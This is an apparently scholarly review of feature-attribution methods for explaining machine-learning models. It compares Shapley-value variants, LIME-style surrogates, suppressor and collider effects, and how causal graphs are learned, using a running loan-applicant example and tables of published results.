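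Janzing and colleagues reject conditional averages because these can give credit to a feature that the model ignores, as happened with housing at the simpler bank. The nullity axiom does not rule this out, because it applies to the expected scores used in the calculation, and learning the applicant's housing changes the conditional expected score.

SHAP was originally defined with conditional averages, but its software used marginal averages as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal averages are the right choice and that attempts to make them more conditional are a mistake. In their experiments with linear models, marginal values came closer to the benchmark, which was each coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. But that benchmark is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the experiments can't show which definition is better.

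### What the conditional average assumes

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, argues that conditional averages contain causal assumptions of their own. In the lender's chain, with the model that returns salary, revealing education first would give attributions of 0.8 for education and 0.2 for salary, which would be appropriate if education influenced salary. If salary influenced education, revealing salary first would give 0 for education and 1 for salary. The conditional Shapley values, 0.4 and 0.6, are the averages of these two results. The method treats correlated features as if each caused the other, which Rozenfeld considers a basic statistical error.

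Marginal averages create combinations of features that no person could have, but Rozenfeld considers this a practical problem that can often be reduced, and so prefers marginal averages. Rozenfeld also welcomes methods that use explicit causal knowledge.

### Choosing by purpose

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* defends both averages, each for its own purpose, and compares them on two tasks.

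The first task used a logistic regression that predicts defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. Simulated applicants set up to ten features to the population average, in the order suggested by their Shapley values. Their predicted risk fell much further when they followed marginal values. This result follows almost directly from the definitions, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly how much the output would change if the feature moved to its average. The test also measured only the model's prediction, not whether anyone became more likely to repay.

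The second task is to find genes that determine how leukaemia cells respond to a drug. The gene activity came from real patients, but the researchers simulated the response as the summed activity of 40 of the 1,000 genes, plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They trained a lasso model on this data. Conditional values found more of the 40 genes than marginal values did. A lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and conditional averages give the dropped genes some of the credit.

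Marginal values also recovered more of the true genes with an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated features, than with the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional averages took six hours.

Conditional averages can credit a feature that the model doesn't use. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* describes a model trained on US health survey data to predict death within five years, in which body mass index received credit even though it was left out of the training data. An auditor could use this to check whether a model tracks a protected characteristic through other features.

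### A stable attribution that misleads

Suppose a lender wants to estimate each applicant's regular income. The form has one field for last year's total income and another for one-off payments, such as redundancy money. Total income is regular income plus one-off payments, and the size of these payments is unrelated to regular income. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, describe the same structure with an outcome $s$ and a disturbance $d$:

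$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d,\qquad \hat s=x_1-x_2=s$$

The best model subtracts the one-off payments from the total and is always right. The one-off payments are a suppressor, which means that they contain no information about regular income by themselves, but subtracting them removes noise from the total.

Since the model is linear, a linear surrogate fitted without a penalty has coefficients of 1 for total income and −1 for one-off payments. Every LINEX environment gives this same pair for every applicant, with perfect fidelity and a unidirectionality of 1. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for a classification problem, where LIME's coefficients are roughly proportional to those of the best linear model, so the suppressor gets a nonzero coefficient.

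The coefficients describe the model correctly. If someone raises only the entry for one-off payments by €1,000, the estimate falls by €1,000. But a reader would be wrong to conclude that people with large one-off payments tend to have lower regular incomes. And if the applicant receives another €1,000 in one-off payments, her total also rises by €1,000, so the estimate doesn't change.

Checking stability cannot reveal this misunderstanding, because the coefficients are correct for the model everywhere. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, warn that a method may highlight a suppressor so consistently that people believe it carries essential information about the outcome. Common tests of faithfulness add to the problem, because they remove or scramble a feature and check whether the model's predictions get worse. Removing a suppressor does make predictions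 worse, so a method that highlights it looks faithful.

Collecting real environments with recorded outcomes might not help either. Subtracting one-off payments from the total gives the regular income in every region, so invariant risk minimization would keep both features.

Suppressors also occur outside artificial examples. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may use age to adjust the blood pressure reading. A patient who sees a large attribution for age could wrongly conclude that the disease is more common at some ages.

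### How a collider creates a false association

Total income in the lender's example is a collider, a variable caused by two others. One-off payments and regular income are unrelated across all applicants, but among applicants with the same total income, every extra €1,000 in one-off payments means €1,000 less in regular income. Holding the collider fixed creates an association between its two causes.

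*cc-Shapley* illustrates this with a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. In the example, the blood glucose reading is

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate eaten in grams, $Y$ is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. In this population, 15 per cent have diabetes, whatever they ate that morning.

Suppose the reading is 135. The formula implies a 66 per cent chance of diabetes if the patient ate 60 grams of carbohydrate, but only 0.3 per cent if the patient ate 100 grams, because breakfast then accounts for most of the high reading. Conditional Shapley values for the outcome therefore give a large breakfast a negative attribution, as if it protected against diabetes.

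To avoid this, *cc-Shapley* treats the feature under study differently from the other features, which form its context. The method observes the feature but intervenes on the context:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Bigl(\mathbb E[Y\mid X_j,do(S)]-\mathbb E[Y\mid do(S)]\Bigr)$$

The sum runs over all sets $S$ of features other than $X_j$. If someone sets the glucose reading to 135 by hand, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes. Knowing what the patient ate then reveals nothing about diabetes, so breakfast gets zero credit. The reading itself still gets credit, because the method observes the feature under study rather than setting it.

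The same calculation works for the lender. Suppose the average applicant has a total income of €37,000, including €2,000 in one-off payments. The woman from the earlier examples has a total of €34,000, including €4,000 in one-off payments, so her regular income is €30,000, which is €5,000 below average. If both components are normally distributed and regular income has twice the standard deviation of one-off payments, the attributions in thousands of euros are:

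| Method | Total income | One-off payments |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | −3 | −2 |
| Conditional Shapley values | −3.7 | −1.3 |
| Causal Shapley values | −4 | −1 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | −5 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley values | −3.7 | 0 |

Causal Shapley values still credit the suppressor, one-off payments, even with the correct graph, because they explain the model's estimate and the model uses those payments. The cc-Shapley values instead explain regular income itself. They don't add up to the shortfall of 5 because the method doesn't satisfy the efficiency axiom.

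Do-Shapley values also explain the outcome, but they would give both features zero because neither causes regular income. They would also give zero to the glucose reading, which is an effect of diabetes. A doctor would find cc-Shapley values more useful when looking for symptoms but would need do-Shapley values to look for causes.

### Testing cc-Shapley

*cc-Shapley* includes an experiment on 3,000 random linear systems, each with eight features and an outcome. The program measured one feature's coefficient alone, while observing a second feature, and while intervening on that second feature. When the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient a lot, while intervening on it left the coefficient almost unchanged. The program learned each causal graph from the data, using an algorithm designed for such linear systems.

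In a second experiment, on simulated diabetes patients, a high body mass index increased the risk of diabetes. Conditional Shapley values gave the high index a negative attribution because glucose and average blood sugar acted as colliders, but the cc-Shapley values were positive.

The third experiment used real measurements of eight proteins and took one of them, PKA, as the outcome. On its own, the protein PKC had a slight positive association with PKA. Its conditional Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values were slightly positive. The correct attributions are unknown, so the agreement between the cc-Shapley values and the simple association suggests only that the method removed the collider's effect.

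Looking at each feature alone would also avoid colliders, but it misses features that matter only together. For example, an outcome might occur only when exactly one of two independent conditions holds, each with a 50% chance. The paper's example, the product of two features coded 0 and 1, does not show this, because a value of 1 for either feature makes a product of 1 more likely. cc-Shapley requires the full causal graph, without hidden common causes, and two fitted models for every combination of feature and context.

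### Removing suppressors without a graph

Gjølbye and colleagues propose a method that needs training data but no graph. PatternLocal first fits a linear surrogate, as LIME does. It then looks at real records near the applicant and measures how each feature varies with the surrogate's output $\tilde y$. Without a penalty, the new attributions are

$$a=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,\tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y)}$$

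where records closer to the applicant count more. In the lender's example, the surrogate's output equals regular income. Across all applicants, one-off payments don't vary with it, so their attribution changes from −1 to 0, while total income keeps its attribution of 1.

The correction depends on a wide neighbourhood. Gjølbye and colleagues' proof for a nonlinear example uses the covariances of the whole population, although the method gives nearby records more weight. Selecting people with nearly the same total income is selecting on a collider, which brings back the false association. In a very narrow neighbourhood around the applicant, PatternLocal would assign 1/2 to total income and −1/2 to one-off payments, so one-off payments, the suppressor, would again look as important as total income.

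The method did well on artificial images in which simple shapes determined the class and smoothed background noise created suppressors. On the nonlinear tasks, it usually highlighted the shapes more accurately than LIME, integrated gradients and other attribution methods. But when the shapes could move and rotate against smoothed noise, simple edge-detection filters did as well or better. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned every method's settings on images for which they knew the correct explanation, which a bank or its customers could not do.

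### Attributions that follow brightness

Suppressors are only one reason an attribution may highlight something uninformative. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations of image classifiers depend more on what the model learned or on what stands out in the picture.

They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs to train neural networks under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it helped to identify dogs. In the second, it appeared on half of the dogs and half of the cats, and in the third it never appeared. The table shows how well the networks separated cats from dogs, where a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

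| Watermark in training | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Never | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row did much worse when the watermark stopped being informative, so they had learned to use it as a clue. A good explanation should distinguish them from the networks in the second row.

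Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP. They divided the average importance of pixels in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. This ratio was about 2 when the test picture had a watermark and about 1 when it did not, however the network had been trained. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the ratio. Whether the watermark had been informative or evenly distributed in training explained only 2 to 3 per cent. The methods assigned watermarks even more importance in networks trained without any.

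To find out what the methods were responding to, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels had low values. The pictures looked the same and the networks classified them about equally well, but the gradient-based version of SHAP now gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was present. Integrated gradients did the same for networks that had seen watermarks in training. This is probably because the baseline in integrated gradients is often zero, so pixels with higher values are further from it and tend to get larger attributions.

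A second study changed the lightness of 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter pictures, whether or not lightness had been a clue in training.

These results are a problem even for someone who only wants to know about the model, because the methods barely distinguished networks that used the watermark as a clue from those that did not. The results are weaker evidence that the highlighted pixels were irrelevant to the networks, because a network trained with evenly distributed watermarks may use those pixels to subtract the watermark from the animal behind it. They are also little evidence about LINEX on tabular data, such as a loan form, which has no bright edges. Clark and colleagues tested one type of neural network and did not test LIME.

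### Whether to report a suppressor

Someone who wants a faithful account of the model can reply that it should cover every feature the model uses, including suppressors. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model's decision from its statistical relation to the outcome. A suppressor influences the decision but is statistically unrelated to the outcome.

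The reply is convincing when the question is about the model. Suppose a clerk enters the applicant's one-off payments as €14,000 instead of €4,000, and the lender's estimate falls from €30,000 to €20,000. An explanation that assigned zero to this field would hide the cause of the error, while LINEX would identify it.

The number an explanation assigns to a feature doesn't by itself show why the model uses that feature. Haufe and colleagues consider a hiring model that puts weight on a protected characteristic such as sex. The model may use sex to predict performance, or to remove differences between men and women from another feature. A regulator might judge these cases differently, and telling them apart requires knowledge about the data.

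Marginal averages are also limited when people ask about things that are not the model's inputs. A bird classifier receives pixels, but a user may want to know whether a curved beak affected its answer, and a beak's shape is harder to change than a field on a form. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) therefore labels pictures with understandable features and learns a causal graph of these features and the model's prediction. An arrow from a feature to the prediction marks a cause, while other marks show that a hidden common cause may explain the association. The graph still describes the model, but it also depends on how beaks, feathers and other features occur together in the pictures.

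What an explanation should describe depends on the user's question:

| Question | What the explanation should describe | Suitable approach |
|---|---|---|
| Which fields does the model use, and which could a developer remove? | The model | Direct queries or marginal Shapley values |
| Did a wrong entry lower my score? | The model near my application | Direct queries, or LINEX if the direction is stable |
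| Does the model follow a protected characteristic that is missing from the form? | The model and correlations in the data | Conditional Shapley values |
| Does that characteristic affect the score through other features? | The model and causal relations between people's features | Asymmetric or causal Shapley values |
| Has the model learned a misleading clue? | The model and the origin of the data | Attributions, plus a check of how the feature relates to the outcome |
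| Which measurements help to recognise a disease? | The disease | cc-Shapley values |
| What causes the disease? | The disease | Do-Shapley values or an experiment |

Debugging often requires more than one of these answers. A developer who learns from LINEX that a hospital's model relies on a measurement still has to find out whether that measurement reflects the disease, corrects another measurement, or only identifies the machine that took it. A patient contesting a decision may at first need to know only whether the hospital entered the measurement correctly.

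## Where the causal graph comes from and what errors in it do

Unlike a debt adviser who only queries the bank's model, anyone who calculates causal Shapley values has to say how features affect one another, such as whether education raises salaries. Heskes and colleagues call it "hardly realistic" to expect a fully specified causal model in practice. Instead, experts may draw a graph from what they know, users may state only which features come before others in the causal order, or a program may infer the graph from data.

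### Graphs that people supply

Experts can draw a detailed graph when scientists have studied the system. Databases record which genes regulate one another, for example, but nobody keeps a comparable one for loan applications. A partial ordering of the features is easier to defend because it requires fewer assumptions. For the census data, Frye and colleagues specified only that four demographic features come before the other eight.

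With a partial ordering, the user must still decide how features in the same group are related. For the bike rentals, Heskes and colleagues admit they had "no clue" how to represent the relations between the weather features. They assumed that the weather features influence one another and that a hidden common cause links the two seasonal features. *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations*, a guide to software for these methods, describes the same choice.

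A graph can also come from a language model. For *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking whether the ordering of the census features was reasonable. The response described the ordering as unrealistic because it has no arrows among the last eight features, and proposed a graph with 26 arrows, including one from education to occupation. Unlike the ordering, the new graph does not put race and native country before marital status. Lee and colleagues do not claim that this graph is causal. Replacing the ordering with it noticeably changed the attributions.

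### Why data may not settle an arrow

If education and salary are normally distributed in the lender's chain, there are two ways to generate the same records:

$$X_1\sim N(0,1),\quad X_2=0.8\,X_1+\varepsilon$$

$$X_2\sim N(0,1),\quad X_1=0.8\,X_2+\varepsilon'$$

Here $X_1$ is education, $X_2$ is salary, and each noise term has variance 0.36 and is independent of the cause. In the first version education influences salary, and in the second salary influences education. Both versions produce the same joint normal distribution, with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, so no amount of data can favour one arrow over the other.

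The explanations still differ. For the model that returns salary, the applicant's causal Shapley values are 0.4 for education and 0.6 for salary if education influences salary. If salary influences education instead, do(education = 1) leaves the expected salary at 0, so the values are 0 for education and 1 for salary.

This error grows with the strength of the link. If one unit of education raises the expected salary by $\alpha$, and one unit of salary raises the score by $\beta$, the formulas in Bucur's slides imply that reversing the arrow moves $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ of the attribution from education to salary. With $\alpha=0.1$ instead of 0.8, the applicant's attributions would change by only 0.05.

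A third feature sometimes reveals the direction. *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations* (Li, Tran and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three graphs, A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C. All three imply that A and C are unrelated among cases with the same B, so data cannot distinguish them. If B is a collider (A → B ← C), A and C are related only among cases with the same B, so data can distinguish this graph from the other three.

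The PC algorithm, a standard method of causal discovery, uses this difference. It starts with a line between every two features and deletes a line if the two features are unrelated once some set of other features is held fixed. It then directs the lines that form colliders, along with any others whose direction follows from these, and leaves the rest undirected. In the lender's chain, PC would find the line between education and salary but not its direction.

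Other algorithms use the noise to infer an arrow's direction. Suppose education is 0 or 1, luck is 0 or 1, all combinations are equally likely, and salary is the sum of the two. Salary then varies by the same amount at either level of education. But how much education varies depends on salary. If salary is 0 or 2, education is certain, and if salary is 1, education is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only an arrow from education to salary therefore fits noise that is independent of the cause. This asymmetry disappears when the relationship is linear and the noise is normally distributed, as in the lender's chain.

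### Making neighbours from a learned graph

CALIME looks for such asymmetries in real data and uses the resulting graph to generate neighbours for LIME. *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Cinquini and Guidotti, 2022) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to a 24-year-old with little education. LIME might query the model about a 24-year-old with a doctorate. If CALIME finds an arrow from age to education, it changes education only when it also changes age.

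The method fits a distribution to every feature that has no causes in the graph and a regression to every other feature. For each neighbour, it redraws some of the features without causes and recalculates the features that depend on them. The rest of the procedure is the same as LIME's.

The discovery step assumes additive noise, no hidden common causes, no feedback between features and no selection bias in the records. It also requires continuous features, so CALIME could not handle the housing field on a loan form.

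Cinquini and Guidotti explained random forests and neural networks trained on five public data sets. They compared CALIME with LIME, DLIME and F-LIME. DLIME uses clusters of real records, while F-LIME draws realistic neighbours from a generative network and uses no causal graph. The table shows fidelity as $R^2$ for four of the data sets.

| Data | LIME | DLIME | F-LIME | CALIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
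| Banknotes | 0.657 | 0.608 | 0.643 | 0.661 |
| Red wine | 0.489 | 0.611 | 0.625 | 0.683 |
| Image segments | 0.398 | 0.413 | 0.446 | 0.453 |
| Breast tumours | 0.650 | 0.705 | 0.715 | 0.726 |

CALIME has the highest fidelity in every row, but F-LIME achieves at least 70 per cent of CALIME's improvement over LIME on every data set except the banknotes. Most of the gain on those data sets probably comes from realistic neighbours rather than from the arrows in the causal graph. As in the tests of ABLE, each method's figures come from its own neighbours, so they are not strictly comparable. CALIME's explanations of similar records were more stable than LIME's only when more than four features varied, and CALIME took about ten times as long as LIME.

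These results do not show whether the learned graphs were correct, because nobody knows the true ones. For the breast tumours, the program inferred the relations among 30 features (435 pairs) from 141 records.

Even a correct graph can make the explanation ambiguous. As written, the algorithm computes education exactly from age in every neighbour whose age has changed, so the surrogate has little information about which of the two features the model uses.

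### Reweighting attributions by estimated effects

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, run the PC algorithm on the features together with the recorded outcome. They then use a method called IDA to estimate by regression how strong each arrow is. If PC leaves some lines undirected, IDA estimates the effects for each graph that fits the data, and Causal SHAP uses the mean for each arrow. Multiplying the strengths along every path from feature $i$ to the outcome and adding up the paths gives the feature's total effect $W_i$. The final attribution is

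$$\phi_i^{\text{new}}=c\,\frac{|W_i|}{\sum_j |W_j|}\,\phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is a Shapley value calculated with interventions on the learned graph, and $c$ makes the attributions add up to the difference between the score and the average score. The method assumes that there are no hidden variables, and it simulates each feature from its causes with a linear regression and normal noise.

The factor $c$ can reverse every sign. Suppose two features have Shapley values of 3 and −2, so the score is 1 above average, and their weights are 0.2 and 0.8. The weighted values are 0.6 and −1.6, which add up to −1. To bring the total back to 1, $c$ must be −1. The final attributions are then −0.6 and 1.6, so the feature that raised the score appears to have lowered it.

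Causal SHAP gives an attribution of zero to any feature with no path to the outcome in the learned graph, even if the model relies heavily on that feature. In one artificial data set, smoking and stress raise both lung cancer risk and coffee consumption, but coffee has no effect on the risk. Causal SHAP gave coffee zero, while KernelSHAP gave it 1.95. Zero is correct as a measure of coffee's effect on the disease, but KernelSHAP's value suggests that the model used coffee to predict the disease.

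Ng and colleagues used the SHAP values of a model without coffee as the correct answer. For smoking and stress, the squared errors sum to 0.017 for Causal SHAP and 1.64 for the next best method. But PC had recovered the true graph, both here and in a second artificial data set. Colliders in both graphs determine the direction of every arrow, so neither test includes an ambiguous case like the lender's chain.

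They also used two medical data sets, with 31 and 21 features, whose true graphs are unknown. They revealed features to a random forest in order of importance and scored how well it separated patients from others, where a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Graph | Irritable bowel syndrome | Colorectal cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal SHAP | Learned | 0.859 | 0.627 |
| Conditional Shapley values | None | 0.859 | 0.624 |
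| KernelSHAP | None | 0.855 | 0.626 |
| Independent SHAP | None | 0.853 | 0.589 |
| Shapley Flow, which credits arrows | Learned | 0.827 | 0.587 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | Learned | 0.823 | 0.618 |

Causal SHAP's lead over the best graph-free method was below 0.001 on both data sets, while the standard deviation between runs was 0.01 to 0.04. The other two methods with a learned graph did worse than KernelSHAP. These results provide no evidence that learning a graph helped, although the test measures how well a method finds the features the model needs, which is not the purpose of asymmetric values.

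### Learning only the arrows into the prediction

Li, Tran and colleagues avoid most of the ambiguity by learning only part of the graph. They add the model's prediction to the graph as a variable. The prediction influences none of the features, so any arrow between it and a feature must point into the prediction. The program therefore only needs to find which features have such an arrow.

For a feature with the values 0 and 1, they define the explanatory causal effect as

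$$P(y\mid do(X_i=1),do(X'=x'))-P(y\mid do(X_i=0),do(X'=x'))$$

where $y$ is the prediction and $x'$ contains the person's other features. They prove that ordinary conditional probabilities are enough to calculate this effect if two main assumptions hold. There must be no hidden common causes, and every independence in the data must follow from the graph, a condition called faithfulness.

Faithfulness fails for a model that returns 1 if exactly one of two features is 1, so the tests may discard both features. The method therefore also tries combinations of features.

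The local graph is easier to learn because it leaves out how the features influence one another. For the lender's model that returns salary, education would get zero, so the method cannot reveal the indirect influence that motivates causal Shapley values. Anyone who can query the model can find a feature's direct effect with two queries and no graph. The method is more useful to someone who has a table of past decisions but cannot submit new applications.

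For one person in the census data with a predicted low income, being unmarried had an estimated effect of 0.307. If the model always gives the same answer to the same inputs, the true effect with everything else fixed can only be −1, 0 or 1. The estimate is a fraction because the program holds only some of the other features fixed, to keep enough similar records for comparison, and so averages over people who differ in other ways.

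Li, Tran and colleagues compared their local explanations with those of LIME and Shapley values on one case each from the census, German credit and mushroom data sets. On the census case, all three methods shared four of the five leading features. On the credit case, their three leading single features all agreed with LIME, and two also agreed with Shapley values. Their explanations also agreed with LIME's for a text and a picture of a face. Agreement with LIME is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, because LIME may be wrong too.

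### How accurate learned graphs are

In *CausalArena*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 discovery methods on 1,200 simulated systems with known graphs. They scored each method by F1, which is 1 if the method finds every arrow and adds no false ones. If a method draws as many arrows as the true graph contains, F1 is the share it gets right. One of the methods is a control that puts the variables in random order and regresses each on the earlier ones.

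| Method | Randomly generated systems | Everyday processes, such as lending | Systems based on scientific formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-order control | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

PC, which Causal SHAP relies on, scored only slightly higher than the control. But it made about half as many errors on the randomly generated systems, 115 per graph compared with 218, because it drew fewer arrows. The last three methods are neural networks trained before the test on large collections of mostly simulated systems.

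Their accuracy dropped on 13 real data sets. Without data from interventions, CDFM did best with 0.39, followed by TabCausal with 0.34, while FoundCause fell to 0.21. Li, Liu and colleagues warn that the "true" graphs for these data sets came from experts or earlier experiments and that nobody has independently verified them, so some arrows counted as errors may be correct.

More records would help only up to a point. On simulated systems with 30 variables, FoundCause's score rose from 0.43 with 100 records to 0.64 with 1,000, but only to 0.66 with 10,000.

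Finding the direction of a single arrow is easier. *FoundCause* (2026) reports results on the Tübingen pairs, which are pairs of real-world variables in which one influences the other. FoundCause was right about the direction for 76.5 per cent of the pairs, or 68.4 per cent with the benchmark's weights. The best weighted result of any method was 69.8 per cent, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

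### Changing one arrow at a time

Lee and colleagues tested how much errors in a graph affect attributions. They used ChatGPT's graph of the census data, which has 12 features and 26 arrows, and a neural network that predicts high incomes. Each attribution was a feature's average contribution to the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. With these settings, the method is equivalent to asymmetric Shapley values.

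They changed the graph, recalculated the attributions and measured the relative shift

$$\frac{\lVert\psi'-\psi\rVert_2}{\lVert\psi\rVert_2}$$

where $\psi$ contains the original attributions and $\psi'$ the new ones. Removing any one of 14 arrows makes no difference, because the other arrows still force the same order. For example, age still comes before occupation without a direct arrow, since age comes before education and education before occupation. Lee and colleagues removed each of the other 12 arrows in turn and separately tried 20 random additions, some of them absurd, such as an arrow from marital status to race.

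Most of these changes shifted the attributions by less than 0.05, and the correlation between old and new attributions stayed above 0.97. Changes to a few important arrows had larger effects, as did cuts that split the graph in two. The order of the features often makes little difference to a single feature's attribution. For example, capital gains contributed 1.7 percentage points when they came after marital status and before capital losses, and 2.0 points when that order was reversed.

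The test did not include reversing an existing arrow. For the model that returns salary, deleting the only arrow in the lender's chain changes the asymmetric values from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.6), a relative shift of 0.69. Reversing the arrow instead changes them to (0, 1), a relative shift of 1.37. With twelve features, one reversed arrow would usually matter less, but a learned graph may contain many errors. If a program drew 26 arrows for the census data with an F1 of 0.39, about ten would be right, 16 would be wrong and 16 true arrows would be missing. Averages over many people can also hide larger changes in one person's explanation.

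### A wrong graph or no graph

An explanation meant to describe people's lives can contain a causal error even if it uses no graph. The table shows the attributions for education and salary when the model returns salary. They are marginal Shapley values without a graph and causal Shapley values with one.

| True direction | Correct | Without a graph | Assuming education → salary | Assuming salary → education |
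|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education → salary | 0.4, 0.6 | 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| Salary → education | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0, 1 |

The graph-free explanation is the same as the one that assumes salary influences education, so it is wrong exactly when education influences salary. If education does not influence salary, a user who draws an arrow from education to salary is wrong instead. Either error moves 0.4 from one feature to the other, so in this example drawing the arrow reduces the expected error only if the arrow is more likely right than wrong. An arrow from age to education is almost certainly right, but one between marital status and working hours is much less certain.

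A user who is unsure which graph is right could average over the possible ones. Someone who thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that education influences salary would report 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 for education and 0.7 for salary. Ng and colleagues plan to combine several graphs in future work. Reporting the range for education, 0 to 0.4, may be more informative than the average, because 0.3 is wrong under either graph. From the range, the applicant can learn that her education did not lower her score, whichever direction the arrow points.

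The case for explaining a decision without a causal graph is stronger when the question concerns only the form, because the entries on it do not influence one another. A bank checking for discrimination needs causal knowledge, but it can start with the arrows it can be most confident about, such as those from age and sex to later circumstances. It can then change each doubtful arrow in turn, as Lee and colleagues did, and ask experts about the arrows whose changes alter the attributions most.

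## What stability gains and costs in tests

Nearly all the published evidence on LINEX comes from experiments that Dhurandhar and colleagues ran on small models in 2022 and 2023. LINEX usually gave more stable explanations than competing methods, but in several tests its surrogate reproduced the model's outputs less accurately. Some of the scores in these experiments also favour explanations that contain little information.

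### Five scores

Let $f$ be the black-box model, $g_x$ the surrogate that explains case $x$, and $w_x$ its attributions. $N(x)$ contains the three to ten cases in the test data that are most similar to $x$. Two of the scores measure fidelity:

$$\text{infidelity}=\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\,\bigl|f(x)-g_x(x)\bigr|$$

$$\text{generalized infidelity}=\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{x'\in N(x)}\bigl|f(x)-g_{x'}(x)\bigr|$$

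Infidelity is the surrogate's error for the person it explains. Generalized infidelity is the error when a similar person's surrogate makes the prediction. A third score measures how much the attributions of similar people differ:

$$\text{coefficient inconsistency}=\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{x'\in N(x)}\lVert w_x-w_{x'}\rVert_1$$

Lower is better for all three measures. Suppose the bank's model gives the refused applicant a score of 0.42. Her surrogate predicts 0.43 for her and has a salary slope of 0.03 per thousand euros. The surrogate for a similar man predicts 0.40 for her and has a salary slope of 0.05. Her infidelity is then 0.01, and the man contributes 0.02 to each of her generalized infidelity and coefficient inconsistency.

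Class attribution consistency applies only to classifiers. For each class, it separately averages the members' attributions and feature values, then correlates the two lists. The score is the mean correlation over all classes, and 1 is the best value. The last metric, unidirectionality, measures how consistently attributions keep their sign.

### The tests and the overall count

| Data | Black-box model | Performance on test data | Neighbours per explanation |
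|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | Random forest | 93% accuracy | 10 |
| Medical survey | Random forest | $R^2$ of 0.325 | 500 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | Neural network | 87% accuracy | 100 random or 500 realistic |
| CIFAR10 (small colour photographs) | Neural network | 95% accuracy | 100 random or 500 realistic |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | Naive Bayes | 75% accuracy | 100 |

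Dhurandhar and colleagues compared LINEX with LIME, with the average of LIME's attributions over the two LINEX environments, and with MeLIME and MAPLE, which use realistic neighbours. In each comparison, LINEX used the same neighbours as the other method. The results are averages over five kernel widths.

LINEX was significantly better in 21 of 40 comparisons and worse in 5, and the other 14 were undecided. Its clearest losses were in fidelity.

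### Results with random noise

An outsider who can only query the model usually has to make neighbours by adding random noise.

| Data | Method | Infidelity | Generalized infidelity | Coefficient inconsistency | Unidirectionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | LIME | 0.015 | 0.132 | 0.319 | 0.646 |
| Iris | Averaged LIME | 0.015 | 0.077 | 0.143 | 0.704 |
| Iris | LINEX | 0.013 | 0.052 | 0.044 | 0.802 |
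| Medical survey | LIME | 0.158 | 0.214 | 0.005 | 0.981 |
| Medical survey | Averaged LIME | 0.158 | 0.214 | 0.005 | 0.974 |
| Medical survey | LINEX | 0.130 | 0.164 | 0.003 | 0.979 |

On the flower data, LINEX reduced coefficient inconsistency by 86 per cent without losing fidelity, compared with 55 per cent for averaging. On the medical survey, LINEX was more faithful than LIME and slightly more consistent, but attributions kept their sign equally often with both methods. For images and reviews, Dhurandhar and colleagues could measure only infidelity, because each input has its own regions or words. The evidence that LINEX makes explanations more stable with random noise therefore comes from two data sets, and the gain was large on only one.

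The flowers are also an unusually easy case. The explanations were for the predicted probability that a flower is setosa. This species differs so clearly from the other two that a random forest should give almost every flower a probability near 0 or 1, and similar flowers nearly always the same one. Where the output is flat, the correct slopes are zero, so any method that shrinks attributions becomes more stable and more accurate. A loan model whose scores vary between similar applicants would be a harder test.

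LIME's results for the flowers also varied widely between kernel widths. The standard error over the five widths was 0.132, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.30, nearly as large as the average, so LIME was probably very inconsistent at some widths and much better at others. Dhurandhar and colleagues note that very narrow kernels can behave unexpectedly on tabular data.

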